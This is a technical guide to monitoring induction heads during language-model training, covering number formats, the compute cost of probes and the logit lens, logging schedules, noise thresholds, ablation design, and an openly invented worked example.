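If the attention weights are missing, the trainer can use the basic attention implementation for the probe set alone, which Hugging Face users can select with `attn_implementation` when loading a model. The logging code can also recompute the weights from the queries and keys, including the position encoding and the mask. Short sequences need little memory. The weights for all 128 heads take about 5 megabytes for a 100-token sequence, but about 2 gigabytes for a 2,048-token one.

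Number formats matter most at the start of training, where Xu switched to 32-bit arithmetic, attributing the need to attention values too small for the 16-bit format. This explanation is somewhat puzzling, because attention spread evenly over 256 positions gives each about 0.004, far above the smallest positive 16-bit value of about 0.00000006. Running one early checkpoint in both formats shows whether a given model has the problem.

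The logit lens needs 32-bit arithmetic. The float16 format rounds very small probabilities to zero, which can make the KL divergence infinite. The bfloat16 format, common in training, avoids that, but its values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so many tokens have tied logits and their ranks become arbitrary. Converting rounded logits to 32-bit doesn't recover the lost precision, so the final normalisation and unembedding have to run in 32-bit too.

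### What it costs

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, one multiplication and one addition for each. Training takes about 6N, because the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. For the probe set, this gives

(3,200 × 2N) / (2,100,000 × 6N) ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05% of one training step.

The lens can take more compute per token than the forward pass. Decoding one residual vector takes 2 × 2,048 × 50,000 operations, or about 0.2 billion. Decoding sixteen layers at one position therefore takes 3.3 billion, compared with 2 billion per token for the forward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model. Decoding only the 864 scored positions keeps the total near 0.07% of a training step, compared with about 0.13% for decoding every position.

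Computing the copying scores naively, by passing the output of each of 128 heads through the full unembedding, takes 13 times as much compute as the forward pass at that position. The score needs only the logits of the tokens in the sequence and the average logit over the vocabulary. That average is the dot product of the head's output and the mean unembedding vector, which needs to be computed only once per logging step. With about 50 token vectors and this mean, the compute falls to around 1% of a forward pass.

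Refitting a tuned lens takes much more computation. Belrose and colleagues' recipe uses 66 million tokens and would take about as much computation as 46 training steps with 16 layers to decode in both directions. A trainer could refit the lens for a few saved checkpoints after the run, but not at every logging step.

These figures are operation counts, not running times. If one device runs the probe set while 63 others wait, the lost computing capacity is at least 64 times what the operation count suggests, or about 5% of a training step. Small batches and 32-bit arithmetic increase the loss. Running the probe set on a separate machine, from a copy of the weights, avoids the wait.

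### When to log

Saving checkpoints only every 1,000 steps can miss the entire period in which an ability develops. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a 51-million-parameter model that learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. Its accuracy was 5% at step 400 and 92% at step 1,000. (The paper gives both 50% and 98% for step 800.) The step-1,000 checkpoint alone would not show how the ability formed. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia rather than OLMo for this reason.

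Even checkpoints 200 steps apart can be too far apart. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that five induction heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters all reached a high participation ratio between steps 800 and 1,000, and calls this window very tight. But the run had 89 checkpoints over 17,600 steps, or about one every 200, so the window is no wider than the gap between two checkpoints, and the heads could have changed together or one after another.

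A sensible schedule starts from the predicted onset, which is about step 390 for Pythia's batch size and context length:

| Steps | Log every | Number of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 20 steps | 100 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 200 steps | 40 |
| 10,001 to 143,000 | 1,000 steps | 133 |

All 273 logs together take less computation than one training step. In a run with different settings, the period of dense logging should scale with the predicted onset, with a wide margin because the prediction can be off by half or more.

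A training run needs checkpoints as well as logs, because removing a head requires the model's weights. Keeping every set of weights from the dense period would take about 400 gigabytes. Keeping only the last five uses less storage, and the trainer can store those permanently once a head's score starts to rise. The trainer then has weights from just before the change as well as after it.

### Where noise ends

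A head's match score will sometimes be above average by chance. To measure how far above, Xu replaced the correct position with a randomly chosen ordinary one and recomputed the selectivity ratio, 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints.

| Step | 99th percentile of random ratios | Highest random ratio | Best real head | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
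| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile hardly changes, so Xu concludes that one threshold can serve for the whole run. The maximum is useless as a threshold because at three of the five checkpoints it exceeds the best real head's score and would have rejected every induction head in the model. Xu attributes these extreme values to heads that concentrate their attention on one position, which a random draw occasionally hits.

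The test starts at step 1,000, so it doesn't cover the steps before the rise, when a trainer most needs a threshold. The logging code therefore computes a new floor at each log. It takes each head's average attention at 40 distances that have no special meaning in the repeated blocks, which gives 5,120 values for 128 heads, and sets the floor at their 99th percentile. About one head will exceed the floor by chance at any given step, so a rise should count only if it persists over several logs.

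A head can exceed the floor without being part of the induction circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a ratio of 2 to discard uninteresting heads, although the floor at step 20,000 was slightly above 2. It tested its threshold of 50 for circuit membership by removing heads. In Pythia 1B, the heads above 50 accounted for 94% of the full effect. Lowering the threshold to 30 expanded the circuit from three heads to six.

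In OLMo 1B, the heads scoring above 50 accounted for 95% of the effect, but the model's baseline accuracy was only 1%, or 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The remaining 5% of the effect is therefore a single answer. A membership threshold from one model is little more than a starting point for ablations in another.

### Choosing an ablation

Removing one head at a time can hide a circuit. In the codeword model, four heads in the first layer did most of the retrieval. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed them from the checkpoint at step 4,000:

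| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| The most important of the four | 60% | 1.73 |
| All four | 15% | 1.82 |
| Four others in the same layer | 85% | 1.80 |
| All sixteen in the layer | 13% | 3.96 |

Removing the four other heads instead shows that the damage depends on which heads in that layer are removed. Removing the whole layer does little further harm to retrieval but ruins ordinary prediction, so retrieval accuracy alone would barely distinguish a precise ablation from one that badly breaks the model.

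Removing random heads can also lower induction accuracy considerably. In the 124-million-parameter model, removing six selected heads lowered it from 16.1% to 0.85%, and removing six random heads lowered it to 10.6%. One should use several random groups as controls, especially when recall is low.

The heads to monitor have to be chosen using measurements from the run itself. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained the codeword model from six random seeds, and the same measurement picked out different heads each time, in the first layer for one seed and in the last few layers for the others. Monitoring only the heads that mattered in an earlier run could miss the new circuit altogether.

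### Reading the scores together

| Pattern in the log | Candidate explanations | Ablation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score up, copying flat | The head can't copy yet; it works through later layers; it suppresses the token | Remove the head. The answer's rank stays the same, gets worse or improves, respectively |
| Attention and copying up, recall flat | The answer is rising but not yet first; the head writes too weakly; other heads push the answer down | Remove the head and check the answer's rank. Then restore it and remove the heads with the most negative `write` values |
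| Recall up, no high-scoring head | Many heads each contribute a little; the model copies in another way | Remove the top tenth of heads by attention score, as a group. If recall survives, remove other heads layer by layer |
| Lens shows the answer at an earlier layer, head scores unchanged | The unembedding or scale changed; the same heads write more strongly; another component contributes | Decode both steps with one unembedding. If the shift remains, remove the induction heads below that layer, then the MLPs |
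| Top head falls, recall holds | Another head took over; the old head now supports it; several heads back each other up | Remove the old and new heads separately and together, at both steps |

When a head's attention score has risen but its copying hasn't, a drop in the answer's rank after removing the head doesn't show how the head contributes. It may affect where later heads attend, or it may supply information that they copy. Pattern-preserving ablation distinguishes these by removing the head while keeping the later heads' original attention weights. If the answer's rank no longer drops, the head mattered for where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues found heads in larger models that match and then suppress the token, so copying may never develop.

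When recall stays flat even though both head scores have risen, the answer's rank is a better measure of the ablation's effect than accuracy. If removing the head hardly changes the rank, either its output is too weak to matter or other heads compensate. Removing the suppressing heads can also distinguish these cases. If recall then jumps, the model could already find the answer, but those heads were suppressing it.

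If a model shows recall but no head has a high induction score, the attention offset should be checked before any ablation. If the offset is correct, the mismatch can be real, as it was in some models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on artificial text.

The easiest pattern to overinterpret is the answer appearing at an earlier layer in the logit lens as training proceeds, because a change in the unembedding matrix alone can produce it. If the shift remains when both training steps are decoded with the same unembedding matrix, the `write` values of the induction heads show whether those heads now have a larger effect. Removing the heads at both steps tests whether they cause the shift. If the answer still appears early without them, another head or an MLP must be supplying it.

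The top head's score often falls during ordinary training, so a fall may not indicate damage. A change of data doesn't necessarily lower the score. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that when the 124-million-parameter model was switched from one English web corpus to another, the same five induction heads stayed above the threshold for the next 8,000 steps. A switch to code or to another language could have a larger effect.

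### A worked example

The following invented log shows two heads, A in layer 5 and B in layer 8, in a run with the settings above. The values are for the repeated random blocks.

| | Step 200 | Step 600 | Step 1,200 | Step 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefix matching | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| A: copying | −0.96 | −0.93 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| B: prefix matching | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
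| B: copying | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Noise floor for prefix matching | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Second-copy loss (nats) | 11.2 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 58% | 74% |
| Mean rank of the answer | 21,000 | 12,000 | 300 | 60 |
| KL divergence at layer 8 (nats) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| First layer with a median rank of 10 or better | none | none | 13 | 10 |
| The same, using the unembedding from step 1,200 | – | – | 13 | 12 |

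At step 600, head A's attention score is ten times the noise floor, but its copying score has hardly moved. If its attention score on the non-repeating random sequences is 0.02, the head is comparing tokens rather than looking back a fixed distance. If removing it also leaves the answer's mean rank at 12,000, it can find the right token but doesn't yet help predict it.

The rank has still improved since step 200, from 21,000 to 12,000. If it improved by the same amount on the non-repeating sequences, the model has probably just learned which tokens are common. Without that control, the trainer might take the improvement as the first sign of copying.

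By step 1,200, head A copies and recall has reached 58%. By step 6,000, its attention score has more than halved while recall has gone up. Ablations at both steps, also invented, show what happened:

| Heads removed | Recall at step 1,200 | Recall at step 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 74% |
| A | 17% | 69% |
| B | 57% | 60% |
| A and B | 16% | 11% |
| Two random heads from the same layers | 57% | 73% |

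At step 1,200, the model depends on head A alone. At step 6,000, removing A lowers performance by 5 points and removing B lowers it by 14, but removing both lowers it by 63. Each head can largely compensate for the loss of the other. A trainer who removed only A would wrongly conclude that it had become irrelevant.

The lens rows need the same care. The answer reaches a good rank at layer 13 at step 1,200 and at layer 10 at step 6,000, so the model appears to settle three layers sooner. With the unembedding from step 1,200, the step 6,000 figure is layer 12, a shift of only one layer. Before attributing the other two layers to the new unembedding, the trainer should check that the old one still gives a recall close to 74% from the last layer at step 6,000. If it doesn't, the 12 in the last row is unreliable.

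In this run, the KL divergence is lowest at step 200, when the model can't copy at all, so a low value doesn't mean that the model has nearly reached the right answer.

If this trainer had logged only every 1,000 steps, the first entry would have been at step 1,000, when both of head A's scores were probably already high. The log would not have shown the period when head A could match but not copy.
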